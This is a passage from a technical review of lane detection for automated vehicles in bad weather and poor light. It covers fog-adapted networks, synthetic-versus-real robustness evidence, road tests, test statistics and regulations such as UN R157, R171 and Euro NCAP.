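The comparison may slightly understate how well cleaning can work, because the detector was never trained on cleaned images and could have learned to cope with their flaws. But a developer who can retrain the detector might as well train it on bad-weather images directly. Cleaning also takes time on every frame. The figures above are for an RTX 3090, a powerful desktop graphics card. On the same model of card, Zhang, Ma and colleagues measured a larger CLRNet at 90 images per second, or 11 milliseconds per image, so the slowest cleaning methods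 would almost double the processing time.

### Networks designed for fog

Zhang, Ma and colleagues changed the detector itself. Their network has three additions, each meant to replace something that fog removes.

The network's first stages are a Swin Transformer, which divides the image into patches and compares patches only within small windows. In fog, a window may contain no visible paint. The Global Feature Fusion Module therefore compares every patch in the last stage with every other, however far apart they are. Comparing $N$ patches takes about $N^2$ operations, which would be too slow at full resolution, but by the last stage the network has shrunk the image enough to make it practical.

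The Kernel Feature Fusion Module shares information between lanes. The network generates a small filter for each lane, $k_j$, and uses it to pick out that lane's pixels. The module replaces each filter with a weighted sum of all of them,

$$\hat{k}_i = \sum_j W_{ij}\,k_j,$$

with weights $W_{ij}$ learned in training. A clearly visible lane can thus help locate a faint one beside it.

The Low-level Edge Enhanced Module trains the network to predict edges as an extra task. The target combines the edges that a standard method finds in the foggy image with the edges of the labelled lanes, so the network also has to predict lane edges hidden by fog.

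Together, the modules raised F1@50 from 90.36 to 92.34 on FoggyLane's real photographs and from 77.85 to 78.66 on FoggyCULane's synthetic fog. The global comparison accounted for about half of each gain, and the edge task contributed the least. These gains are far smaller than the 27 points that changing the training images added to CLRNet's score in HG-Lane's fog, but the test sets differ, and every network here, including the baseline, had already trained on fog.

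Using a larger version of the network helped more than all three modules combined. It raised F1@50 to 95.04 on FoggyLane and 79.85 on FoggyCULane, compared with 92.09 and 79.13 for the best rival networks. Zhang, Ma and colleagues tested the modules' separate effects only on foggy images, so the modules may help just as much in clear weather.

FoggyLane is valuable because labeled images of real foggy lanes are rare, but its scores should be treated with caution. The team recorded 1,086 of the 1,423 images in Suzhou and Urumqi between October 2023 and January 2024 and took the other 337 from two online videos. They balanced the training and test sets by type of road scene. Unless they also kept all frames from each drive in the same set, the test set contains near-copies of training frames. The top score of 95 is slightly higher than the best result on CULane's normal frames, which suggests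 that the scenes are easy or that some training frames leaked into the test set.

The larger network is practical to run. After optimisation with NVIDIA's TensorRT software, it processes 38 images per second on a Jetson AGX Orin, a computer made for vehicles and robots.

To handle darkness, *Lane Detection Based on CycleGAN and Feature Fusion in Challenging Scenes* (2025) first trains CycleGAN to turn day images into night images and night images into day images. The lane detector then receives CycleGAN's internal features, which represent the same road in both styles, and an extra training penalty discourages it from giving different answers for the two. The paper reports a gain of 1 to 3.3 F1 points. Unlike adding generated night images to the training set, this method requires running part of CycleGAN on every frame in the vehicle.

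### Adapting during use

Test-time adaptation adjusts the network, without labels, to the images it receives while the vehicle drives. All the methods described so far set the network's weights beforehand.

A common version updates the network's batch normalisation, a step in ResNets and many other networks that rescales each internal feature:

$$\hat{a} = \frac{a - \mu}{\sigma}.$$

Normally the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ used for normalisation come from the training images. Suppose a feature that responds to edges has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 40 in clear weather. A lane marking that gives a response of 120 then has a normalised value of 3. Uniform fog that leaves a quarter of the contrast reduces the response to 30 and the normalised value to 0.75, so later layers may not respond to the marking. If the network recalculates the standard deviation from recent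 foggy frames, the result is 10, which restores the marking's value to 3.

The effect of real fog grows with distance, so a single rescaling of the whole image can't fully correct it. Rescaling also amplifies noise, as dehazing does. Recent video frames are a poor sample because frames from a minute on one straight road look much alike.

Other methods change the network's weights so that its outputs become more confident. Because these methods use no labels, a detector that mistakes the edge of a snowbank for a lane can become more confident in the mistake. They also don't apply directly to DAVE-2 and similar networks, which output a number with no measure of confidence.

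Adaptation also complicates testing, because the network's weights or settings change after the test. Testers would have to evaluate the adaptation process over long drives in changing weather, including the return from fog to clear air.

Lambertenghi and colleagues fine-tuned their network between drives, using correct commands from the controller as labels, and kept it fixed during the tests. They call this "continuous learning", which is a different method. Because their training used labels, their results don't show how well a network would adapt to fog without them.

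### Why training cannot recover a hidden marking

The methods above can help a network use faint evidence. If snow completely covers a marking, however, the image contains no direct evidence of it, and the network can only infer its position from whatever else is visible. For any network that predicts a position $\hat{y}$ from an image $x$, the mean squared error has a lower limit:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y-\hat{y}(x))^2\big] \ \ge\ \mathbb{E}\big[\text{Var}(y \mid x)\big].$$

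The right-hand side is the uncertainty about the true position $y$ that remains after using all the information in the image. More training can bring the network closer to this limit but never below it.

Suppose that on 10% of snowy roads of a certain kind, temporary markings shift the lane 2 metres to the left, but snow hides the paint that would show it. The prediction that minimises squared error is 0.2 metres to the left on every road of this kind. This is wrong by 0.2 metres on the ordinary roads and by 1.8 metres on the others. The RMSE is 0.6 metres, and more training images would not lower it.

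In SnowyLane, UFLD appeared to find hidden markings. Gamerdinger and colleagues trained it only on summer images, yet it scored 0.62 in TuSimple-style accuracy on roads whose markings were completely buried in snow. They explain that all the roads in the dataset have two lanes of a fixed width, so the network could learn this layout in summer and predict it in snow. This prediction would fail on a road with a third lane.

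HG-Lane's gains are consistent with the limit. A detector can learn from its snow images to recognise lane markings in a snowy scene, but the images include few examples of markings covered by snow.

### Inferring the lane from roadside posts

When the paint is hidden, a better solution is to use something that is still visible and has a known position relative to the lane. German rural roads have white posts, called delineators, that are 1 metre tall and stand half a metre outside the edge markings. Gamerdinger and colleagues use them to reconstruct the lanes:

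1. An object detector finds the posts, using either camera images or lidar.
2. The method draws a smooth curve through successive posts on each side of the road. Each section is a Bézier curve, whose shape depends on the positions of two posts and the road's direction at each.
3. It shifts both curves half a metre inwards to get the edge markings.
4. It calculates the number of lanes from the distance between opposite posts. If they are 8 metres apart and a lane is 3.5 metres wide, there are (8 − 1)/3.5 = 2 lanes. The centre line follows from the lane width.

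The calculation takes about 1 to 3 milliseconds. The table compares this method with two ordinary lane detectors on simulated roads in deep snow. The scores are 3D accuracy, the share of lane points placed within 10 centimetres of their correct position on the road.

| Method | Trained in summer | Trained in winter | Trained in winter, with falling snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCNN (camera, lanes) | 0.00 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
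| UFLD (camera, lanes) | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| Faster R-CNN (camera, posts) | 0.00 | 0.73 | 0.09 |
| YOLOv5 (camera, posts) | 0.00 | 0.74 | 0.12 |
| Voxel R-CNN (lidar, posts) | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| PV-RCNN (lidar, posts) | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.72 |

The two camera-based post detectors trained in summer found nothing in snow. They had learned to find white posts against green surroundings, and in winter the surroundings were white too. Training on winter images solved this, but simulated snowfall brought the scores down again. Lidar measures shape and distance, so the colour of the background doesn't affect it, and its scores hardly changed.

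The advantage of posts over ordinary lane detection is less certain than it looks in the table, because some of the 3D scores are hard to believe. In light snow, where the markings are visible, winter training raised SCNN's accuracy in the image from 0.56 to 0.92 but lowered its 3D accuracy from 0.47 to 0.06. Better detection in the image should not make the road positions so much worse, so there may be an error in the conversion from image to road positions. PV-RCNN's score of only 0.15 in summer is also odd. Gamerdinger and colleagues also report a separate safety score from 0 to 1, on which the winter-trained SCNN did slightly better in deep snow (0.98) than the method with PV-RCNN (0.91).

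The method also has a short range. The posts are about 30 metres apart, and often only one more is detectable ahead. At 50 km/h, the car covers the 30 metres between posts in about two seconds. Extending the curve beyond the last post worked for only about 10 metres before the errors became large. On roads without standardised posts, the method doesn't work.

### Event cameras and combined sensors

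Glare and darkness can hide markings that are physically exposed, but a different kind of camera may still detect them. Instead of capturing frames, an event camera outputs a signal from each pixel as soon as the brightness there changes. It also works across a much wider range of brightness than an ordinary camera. However, distant markings produce few events because they hardly move in the image.

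Dong, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *RGB-Event Fusion for Robust Lane Detection*, labelled 11,862 frames of an existing Swiss driving dataset and extended CLRNet to process ordinary images together with the events an event camera records in each 50-millisecond interval. Their network also keeps a memory of earlier frames and receives a map of the edges in the ordinary image. The table gives F1 for CLRNet and the larger version of the combined network.

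| Lighting | CLRNet, ordinary camera | Both cameras | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 79.97 | 81.57 | +1.60 |
| Normal | 79.95 | 82.14 | +2.19 |
| Underexposed | 81.28 | 82.21 | +0.93 |
| Overexposed | 78.51 | 78.03 | −0.48 |

If the event camera's main benefit were its tolerance of extreme light, the gain should be largest in overexposed and underexposed frames. It is largest in normal light. (The smaller version did gain about half a point in overexposed frames and 1.5 in underexposed ones.)

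Much of the gain may not come from the events themselves. When Dong and colleagues simply joined the features from the two cameras, without the memory or the edge map, F1 was 80.34, only 0.37 points above CLRNet. The memory and edge map added the remaining 1.23 points, but a network with only an ordinary camera could also use earlier frames and edges.

The test may also underestimate what event cameras can do. The labels were drawn on the ordinary images, so if glare hid a marking from the annotators, the network could get no credit for finding it in the event data. The study covers only lighting, not fog or snow.

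Adding a sensor can also create a new dependence. For example, the map-construction network HIMap nearly failed without camera images, even though its lidar still worked. Developers who combine sensors should therefore train and test the network with each sensor missing or degraded in turn.

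## Checking the results against real weather and vehicles on the road

Most of the evidence that training on bad-weather images helps comes from artificial weather. A synthetic test may correctly predict which of two networks does better in real weather but wrongly predict how much accuracy each one loses or whether a fix will work. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026), a survey, points out that a system can be stable under altered inputs even when those inputs don't correspond to anything real.

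### HG-Lane's networks on real photographs

Zhao and colleagues collected 200 real photographs each of snow, rain, fog, night and dusk, and labelled the lanes by CULane's rules. They tested two small CLRNets on these photographs. One had been trained on CULane's original images and the other on the same number of images from HG-Lane, five-sixths of which are generated. The scores are F1@50. The last column gives the gap between the HG-Lane network's scores on generated and real images of the same condition.

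| Real photographs | Trained on CULane | Trained on HG-Lane | Gain | Points below generated images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 35.4 | 55.7 | 20.2 | 29.2 |
| Rain | 74.8 | 77.6 | 2.8 | 7.7 |
| Fog | 50.0 | 65.6 | 15.6 | 19.8 |
| Night | 22.5 | 60.0 | 37.6 | 31.6 |
| Dusk | 20.8 | 69.3 | 48.5 | 22.7 |

Training on generated images raised the network's score in every condition, so at least part of what it learned from them was useful on real roads. But its scores on generated images greatly overestimated its performance on real roads. At night, it scored 92 on generated images and 60 on real ones.

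Scores on generated images matched scores on real photographs more closely for weather than for light. In rain and fog, the CULane-trained network's scores on real photographs were within 9 points of those a similar network, trained only on normal images, had achieved on generated ones. In snow, the score on real photographs was 16 points lower than the score on generated images. The gap was 40 points at night and 55 at dusk.

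Darkness alone can't explain the night result, because a CLRNet trained on all of CULane scores about 75 on that dataset's real night frames. The new photographs may come from a different camera or different roads, or the training images may have come only from CULane's normal category. If so, adding CULane's real night frames to the training set might have helped as much as adding generated ones.

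Zhao and colleagues report no clear-weather photographs from the same source, so readers cannot separate the effect of the weather from the effects of the camera and the roads. The labels add more uncertainty because the team that built the method drew them, and an annotator often has to guess where the paint is on a snowy road.

The samples are also small. If each photograph is an independent observation, the standard error of a score is up to 3.5 points, so the gain in rain could be due to chance. The other four gains are too large to be due to chance, unless the photographs come from only a few drives. The paper's overall gain of 15.5 points is lower than the unweighted average of the five gains, 24.9 points. The pooled score apparently gives rain extra weight, perhaps because the rainy photographs show more lanes.

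A better comparison would keep the road and camera the same. *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception* (2026) does this by pairing real frames from the KITTI driving dataset with simulated copies that follow the same camera path frame by frame, and running the same steering network and lane-line segmenter on both. The equivalent for weather would be to drive the same route with the same camera on a clear day and a foggy day.

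### Does robustness to synthetic corruption carry over?

Research on other vision tasks has studied this question with many more images, and two well-known studies seem to disagree. *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (2019) concluded that robustness to synthetic corruptions is connected to robustness in real weather. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, found that little or no robustness carried over from synthetic to natural changes.

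The 2019 study trained an object detector, Faster R-CNN, on ordinary images together with copies repainted in the textures of random paintings. The repainting discourages the network from relying on texture and uses none of the 15 test corruptions. The table gives average precision, except in the last column, which gives the share of the ordinary detector's drop in precision from clear daytime images that training with the repainted copies recovered.

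| Test images | Ordinary training | With repainted copies | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic corruptions (15 types) | 12.2 | 17.2 | 21% |
| Synthetic fog, visibility 150 m | 18.7 | 26.2 | 42% |
| Real rain | 27.6 | 28.0 | almost no loss |
| Real snow | 23.6 | 24.2 | 14% |
| Real night | 21.5 | 22.5 | 12% |

Every result on real images was a gain, but none exceeded one point, and differences that small could come from chance variation between training runs. The rain result is weak evidence either way, because the ordinary detector lost just 0.2 points on the images labelled as rainy, many of which show only a wet road. The largest gain was in fog, but that test used Foggy Cityscapes, whose fog is simulated, so the study has no result for real fog.

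Taori and colleagues compared 204 image classifiers under 213 test conditions. They argued that researchers often mistake a more accurate model for a more robust one. To separate the two, they defined effective robustness as

$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_\text{shifted}(f) - \beta\big(\text{acc}_\text{clean}(f)\big),$$

where $\beta$ is the shifted accuracy that the trend among ordinary models predicts from a model's clean accuracy. On the newer ImageNet test set by Recht and colleagues, for example, a model with 80% clean accuracy should score about 69%. If it scores 71%, its effective robustness is 2 points.

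Among models trained with special methods or extra data, effective robustness to synthetic corruptions had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on the newer ImageNet set, so it accounts for about 6% of the variation. Training on much larger and more varied datasets was the only approach that helped on several natural changes, and it didn't always work. The best such model reduced the drop in accuracy on the newer set from 8.6 points to 7.5.

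However, none of the seven natural changes in this comparison was weather. They included newly collected photographs, neighbouring video frames and images chosen because they had fooled a ResNet-50. A model that tolerates blur or haze would not obviously do better on any of these, so the result does not mean that training on synthetic fog fails in real fog. Taori and colleagues also found an exception to the trend: a model trained on heavily distorted images scored 11.2 points above it on a set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of objects.

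The two studies are therefore compatible. Adding the repainted copies barely changed the object detector's clear-weather score (27.8 before, 27.7 after), so higher overall accuracy does not explain its gains in snow and at night. Those gains pass the test that Taori and colleagues proposed, but they are small.

Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, tested networks that label every pixel of a street scene, all trained on the Cityscapes dataset. They compared the networks' scores under ImageNet-C's corruptions at severity level 3 with their scores on ACDC's real images of bad conditions.

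| Synthetic test | Real test | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of all 15 corruptions | All ACDC conditions | 0.76 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.27 |

Two features of ImageNet-C may explain the weak results. Its fog does not thicken with distance as real fog does, and its brightness corruption makes images brighter, so it is an odd substitute for night. Synthetic frost, which lays a picture of ice over the scene, predicted scores in real fog much better than synthetic fog did, so testers can't choose corruptions by name alone.

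Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that synthetic corruptions are a reliable proxy for comparing models overall. The correlation of 0.76 is weaker support than it seems, because they did not adjust for clean accuracy. Networks that are stronger overall tend to do better on both tests, which could produce a correlation even if synthetic corruptions did not test anything specific to weather. A high correlation also does not measure how much performance drops in real weather. If every network scored 20 points lower in real snow than in synthetic snow, the correlation would be perfect.

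Newer work with vehicles gives limited support to simulated tests. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) ran more than 10,000 simulated scenarios and a small number of experiments with a real vehicle. Perception also got worse in the real experiments, as the researchers expected from the simulations. The two agreed on the direction of the effect, which is easier to achieve than agreement on its size. Practitioners interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026) said that a simulator good enough for testing planning or control may still be unsuitable for testing perception, because reflections, materials and sensor behaviour differ from reality.

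### A full-size car in glare, mud and rain

The most direct evidence on lane following comes from a test on a public street in *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*. Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026) trained one version of a network modelled on DAVE-2 on 292,000 ordinary images, and a second on the same images plus one synthetically corrupted copy of each. Each version steered a Volkswagen Passat three times in each of five real conditions, at 20 km/h along 450 metres of urban road with three curves and parked cars partly blocking the lane.

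| Real condition | Runs completed, ordinary training | Runs completed, with corrupted copies |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Wet road | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Mud on the windshield | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Sun glare | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Raindrops | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

In the four difficult conditions, the network trained with corrupted copies completed all 12 runs and the other completed one. Chance is very unlikely to explain this difference. The runs in normal conditions provide a control, which HG-Lane's real photographs lack, and the team alternated the two networks so that changes in light or traffic would affect both. The training corruptions included synthetic raindrops and glare but nothing close to a wet road, so the benefit extended beyond the conditions imitated in training.

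The result is still limited. The twelve runs add up to 5.4 kilometres, and even if they were independent, twelve successes would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to 22%. The networks had also trained on the same street, although in autumn rather than winter. Because the street has no lane markings, the networks had to find the drivable space between kerbs and parked cars, so their ability to find faint paint was not tested. None of the runs took place in fog or snow.

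The same study injected synthetic corruptions into the live camera images of the ordinary network, which allows a rare comparison of synthetic and real conditions on one car. Synthetic glare caused failures from severity level 3 upwards, and real glare stopped the car on every run. The synthetic raindrop test was misleading, because the car finished its route even at the highest severity level but never got further than 61% of the way with real drops on the windshield. The synthetic test used a shorter route with two turns instead of three, which may account for some of the difference.

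Tests on recorded images did not reliably predict failures on the road either. Lambertenghi and colleagues compared how much each corruption changed the network's steering on a recording with how often the car failed on the road. The rank correlation was 0.56, and none of the five combinations of corruption and strength that changed the steering most on the recording was among the five that caused the most failures on the road. One filter that barely affected the steering on the recording led to a collision near the end of the route.

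The road test did not include synthetic fog or rain because the software took too long to generate them. Fog took 288 milliseconds per frame, and the limit was 33 milliseconds.

### Lane keeping and emergency braking in production cars

Outsiders can't inspect the networks in production cars, so they can only test how the vehicle behaves. AAA, the American motoring organisation, did this in *Effect of Environmental Factors on ADAS Sensor Performance* (2021). It drove four 2020 models (a Buick Enclave, a Hyundai Santa Fe, a Toyota RAV4 and a Volkswagen Tiguan) on a closed course with clear lane markings, and tested lane keeping and automatic emergency braking separately.

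In simulated rain, the car crossed a lane marking in 69% of lane-keeping runs. In the braking test, it hit a stationary dummy car in 17% of runs at 25 mph and 33% at 35 mph. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a car needs about twice as much room to brake at 35 mph as at 25 mph. Late detection that is harmless at 25 mph can therefore cause a collision at 35 mph.

Crossing a line is a much smaller failure than hitting a car, so these percentages do not show that rain harms lane keeping more than obstacle detection. Lane keeping depends on cameras because radar can't detect paint on a flat surface. Emergency braking can also use radar, which rain affects much less. A car may therefore brake for an obstacle in weather that keeps it from finding its lane, or follow its lane well but fail to react to a stopped vehicle.

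AAA compared the wet runs with dry ones and concluded that rain affected both functions. The 69% figure covers only the wet runs, so the increase due to rain is smaller than 69 percentage points if the cars also crossed the line on some dry runs.

The rain was only partly realistic. A nozzle above the windshield sprayed the whole glass, but according to ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International, the water never reached the road. The test therefore left out reflections from wet asphalt, which lowered detectors' scores in LanEvil++, and the wet surface on which the Passat's ordinary network failed two runs out of three. But the spray may have blurred the camera's view more than ordinary rain does. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (2026) argues that a stated rainfall intensity is not enough to make such a test credible, and that testers should also check how realistic the rain is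 and whether it degrades perception as real rain does.

AAA also stamped a mixture of insects and dirt onto the windshields. This did not worsen lane keeping, and no car hit the dummy. Mud on the windshield had stopped the Passat's ordinary network on all three runs, so the effect probably depends on the amount and position of the dirt and on the system being tested.

In October 2024 the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation of about 2.4 million Teslas equipped with the driver-assistance software Full Self-Driving. It followed reports of four crashes in which the software was in use and sun glare, fog or airborne dust had reduced visibility. In one of them the car killed a pedestrian. The investigation concerned whether the software could detect poor visibility and respond appropriately, which is a broader question than whether it could find the lane. A car can hit a pedestrian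 while centred in its lane, so the death alone doesn't show that lane detection failed. Calculating a failure rate would also require knowing how far these cars drove in similar conditions.

### What a vehicle has besides a single image

A production car can do better or worse than its lane network's score suggests, because the network is only one part of it. A map, for example, can supply the shape of a road whose markings are under snow. Ortegon-Sarmiento and colleagues describe a system by Sajeed and colleagues that combines a public street map with motion sensors to locate the vehicle without visible markings. The position has to be accurate, because the car in the earlier lane-departure example has only 0.735 metres to spare on each side. Ordinary satellite navigation can be wrong by several metres, while the Passat's positioning equipment was accurate to about 2 centimetres. Even with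 an accurate position, a map doesn't help if roadworks have moved the lane.

The Passat study also tested a second driving system, which planned its route on a detailed map and used lidar to detect obstacles. The map can help the car follow the road, but it doesn't show parked vehicles. When Lambertenghi and colleagues corrupted the lidar data, most failures were collisions, and only one type of corruption made the car drift off a straight section of road. Under simplified synthetic rain, the system kept 91% of its detections on recorded data, yet the car failed at all three rain strengths. During the drives, parked vehicles briefly disappeared from the lidar detections, which may have been enough to disrupt the planned path.

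Earlier video frames can help when the current one is unclear. Ortegon-Sarmiento and colleagues cite a detector by Zou and colleagues that combines features from several frames and outperformed single-image methods in difficult scenes. This works for short gaps, such as a passing truck or a burst of spray, but not for fog, which can last for an hour. If a car on a straight road is 0.735 metres from the line and pointing half a degree towards it when the markings disappear from view, it will touch the line after 84 metres, or just under three seconds at 30 m/s.

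In most cars on sale, the driver is the last safeguard and can correct a fault that a test on images would count as a failure, but only if there is time to react. In the earlier example of a small constant steering error, the car touched the line after 1.3 seconds, so a driver who takes two seconds to react would be too late even with an immediate warning. Waymo's *study tests the limits of driver assist systems* describes earlier AAA tests in which systems that combined steering with speed control often switched off with little notice. Bad conditions may also affect the warning itself. UNC (2023) cites research by Bauchwitz and Cummings indicating that the sun's position could influence whether a car alerts its driver correctly.

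## Judging whether a system has been shown robust enough to deploy

A driver can't correct every failure in time, so before release a developer has to decide which conditions the system may steer in, and whether the tests are good enough evidence that it can.

### Measurable limits and pass marks

The operational design domain should be defined by quantities that a tester can measure and the vehicle can check. A limit such as "no dense fog" is too vague, because one benchmark's dense fog is about as strong as another's light fog. The limits below are for a hypothetical lane-keeping system on main roads.

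| Condition | What to measure | Example limit |
|---|---|---|
| Fog | Visibility | At least 150 m |
| Rain | Rain rate, and whether the road is wet | Up to 10 mm per hour, wet road included |
| Light | Illumination, and the sun's height and direction | Day or night, but no low sun ahead |
| Markings | Brightness of the paint relative to the road | At least 1.4 times as bright, 20 m ahead |

Operating limits set for each condition separately don't cover combinations of conditions. For example, good results in daytime rain and on dry roads at night don't show that a system will work on wet roads at night, where reflections can look like lane markings. The developer has to test such combinations or exclude them from the conditions in which the system is allowed to operate.

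Each condition also needs its own pass mark, which the team should set before testing. One way to set it is from the space in the lane. The car in the earlier example has 0.735 metres on each side and steers towards a point 20 metres ahead, so a constant curvature error κ moves it off-centre by ½κ × 20². To use at most half the space, κ has to stay below about 0.0018 per metre. This limit is the same in fog and sunshine because the lane's width doesn't change. A pass mark such as 80% of the clean score isn't based on the space in the lane, and it is lower for a network whose clean score is poor.

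Mahin and colleagues rate each object detector by the average share of its clear-weather score that it keeps in fog, rain, snow and darkness. Faster R-CNN gets 0.804, just inside the range they label "moderately robust", although it loses half its score at night. It reaches that range only because it scored higher in fog than in clear weather. If the two scores had been equal, its average would be 0.786, which they label "moderately weak". Setting a pass mark for each condition would prevent a good result in fog from making up for a bad one at night. The average is still worth reporting beside the result for the worst condition, for example to estimate how often drivers will have to take over.

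### How many runs are enough

A measured success rate differs from the true one by chance. With $n$ independent runs and a true success rate $p$, the standard error is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

With 200 runs and a true rate of 50%, the standard error is 3.5 percentage points, so about 95% of such tests would give a result between 43% and 57%.

Video frames are not independent, because a network that misses the lane in one frame will probably miss it in the next. If each drive supplies $m$ frames, and results within a drive have a correlation of $\rho$, the test is worth only

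$$n_\text{eff} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent frames. Suppose the 200 frames come from ten drives and ρ is 0.3. They are then worth about 30 independent frames, and the standard error rises to 9 points.

A system should pass only if the lower end of the uncertainty range for its success rate is above the pass mark. With 184 successes in 200 independent runs, the measured rate is 92%, but a true rate of 88% is still plausible, so the result doesn't establish that the system meets a 90% pass mark.

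When no run fails, the standard error formula gives zero, which is too optimistic. A better method is to solve $(1-f)^n = 0.05$ for $f$, the failure rate at which all $n$ runs would succeed only 5% of the time.

| Independent runs, all successful | Failure rate still possible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 15 | 18% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

If a system completes *n* runs without failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 3/*n*. The Volkswagen Passat completed 15 runs with the network trained on corrupted images, which gives a limit of about 20%. Only three runs tested glare, and the exact limit for those is 63%.

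These figures assume that the team reports every series. A network that fails 10% of the time has a 21% chance of completing 15 runs in a row. If a team tests five such networks and publishes only the best result, the published series has a 68% chance of being perfect.

Road testing alone can't establish very low failure rates. To show with 95% confidence that a system leaves its lane in fog less than once per million kilometres, a developer would need about 3 million kilometres of foggy driving without a single departure. If 3% of driving is in fog, that requires 100 million kilometres in total. Developers therefore have to rely partly on simulation, even though it is uncertain how well simulated weather matches real weather.

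### What ISO 21448 and the UN regulations require

The main international rules mention bad weather but leave most of the numbers to the manufacturer. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise even when nothing has broken, as when a working camera and network can't find the lane in glare. The manufacturer has to look for conditions that trigger such failures, reduce the risk, and argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. It also chooses the acceptance criteria, because the standard sets no minimum visibility or lane-detector score.

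UN Regulation 157 governs the approval of new vehicle types with automated lane-keeping systems in the countries that apply it. These systems control the vehicle themselves while active. The original version, as amended in the United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2022), lists inclement weather and missing lane markings among the events that require the system to ask the driver to take over, which it calls a transition demand. The definition doesn't specify a visibility or rain rate at which weather becomes inclement. The system must also adapt its speed to the weather and continuously check its own performance. The manufacturer declares how far the sensors can detect objects, and the system sets its maximum speed according to its sensors and the surroundings.

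That version limits speed to 60 km/h. In June 2022 the World Forum, the UN body responsible, adopted an increase to 130 km/h, according to *UN R157* (2022), an entry on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules. A supplement recorded in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2025) mainly concerns lane changes. In June 2026 the World Forum adopted regulation number 185, which covers automated driving systems in general, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026).

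Regulation 171 covers systems that help with steering and speed while the driver supervises and stays responsible. The original text, UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), defines system boundaries as "verifiable or measurable" limits. This definition supports a measurable operational design domain, but it leaves the manufacturer to set the limits. Approval involves an audit of the manufacturer's documents, tests on tracks and public roads, and monitoring of cars in use.

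According to the introduction to Regulation 171, a system may not recognise certain environmental conditions, and the driver is expected to stay in control. The definition of "active mode" depends on whether the system "considers itself" to be within its boundaries. A system that fails to recognise fog could therefore remain active in it, even if the manufacturer had excluded fog from those boundaries.

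Regulation 171 is changing too. The World Forum has adopted a supplement on exchanging information about incidents to a newer version of the regulation, the 01 series (GlobalAutoRegs, *UN R171*, 2025). In early 2026, a working party sent the World Forum a draft of the next series, according to GlobalAutoRegs. A separate proposal from April 2026 would clarify the requirements for detecting system boundaries (GlobalAutoRegs, *UN R171*, 2026).

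### How Euro NCAP scores bad weather

Euro NCAP rates new cars for buyers and has no power to approve or ban them. Its lane support tests measure performance in nearly ideal conditions. The July 2026 version of its *Crash Avoidance Lane Departure Collisions Protocol* requires a dry track, visibility over 1 kilometre, no strong shadows and, for daylight tests, more than 2,000 lux. Testers may not drive towards or away from direct sunlight.

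Manufacturers predict how the car will perform at many combinations of speed and sideways drift. For each scenario, testers check three randomly chosen combinations from the standard range and two from a harder, extended range. A car that fails at 30% of the standard combinations it should pass still has a 34% chance of passing all three standard checks.

Euro NCAP treats bad weather, darkness and sun glare as "robustness layers", extra conditions for which a manufacturer can claim points. It has no track test for lane support in rain, fog or glare, although it can request a night test at a road edge. For lane-departure tests, its *Verification conditions for robustness layers* (2026) varies only the planned point of impact and the other vehicle's starting position. Under the scoring formula, adverse weather is worth at most 0.25 of the 20 points for lane departure, so a manufacturer loses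 little by making no claim.

Manufacturers can support a weather claim with little evidence. Euro NCAP's *Field Data Template* (2026) requires at least three video clips of 3 to 5 seconds and an account of how the manufacturer validated the function. It sets no minimum detection rate and accepts some loss of function if the manufacturer can justify it. The table describing the driving data has rows for clear and cloudy skies and for dry, wet and snowy roads, but none for fog, visibility or rain rate. Because the manufacturer selects the clips, the clips can show that the function works in some bad weather but not how often it fails.

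Palao, Schram and colleagues report in *Integrating Robustness in Euro NCAP 2026 Crash Avoidance Assessment* that weather and light are hard to reproduce fairly on a test track, and that during development the programme could not systematically measure how changes in lane markings or darkness affect lane-departure systems. They expect official tests from 2026 onwards to provide more evidence. For now, a good lane-support rating is only weak evidence that a system will work in fog.

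### Recognising that conditions have left the domain

A visibility limit works only if the vehicle can tell when visibility has fallen below it, which is also a central issue in the US investigation of Tesla's software. In uniform fog, a camera can estimate visibility from the contrast of the same lane marking at two distances:

$$\beta = \frac{\ln(C_1/C_2)}{d_2 - d_1}.$$

In the earlier fog example, the marking's contrast is 66 grey levels at 20 metres and 27 at 50 metres, which gives β = 0.03 per metre, or a visibility of 100 metres. A system with a minimum visibility of 150 metres should therefore hand over control. The estimate is wrong if the paint is more worn at one distance than at the other, and the camera has to find the marking before it can make the estimate. Light and rain sensors, a mismatch between the map and the detected lane, or a detected lane that keeps disappearing can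 provide further warning.

The monitor needs its own pass mark. Suppose it detects 95% of foggy driving and raises a false alarm during 1% of clear driving. If fog makes up 3% of driving, about a quarter of the monitor's warning time will be in clear weather, and drivers may start to ignore it.

### Confidence that stays high when the network is wrong

A network's own confidence seems an easy way to detect trouble, but the usual check on it can miss the worst failures. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts detections into groups $B_m$ by confidence and compares each group's average confidence with the share that were correct:

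$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|,$$

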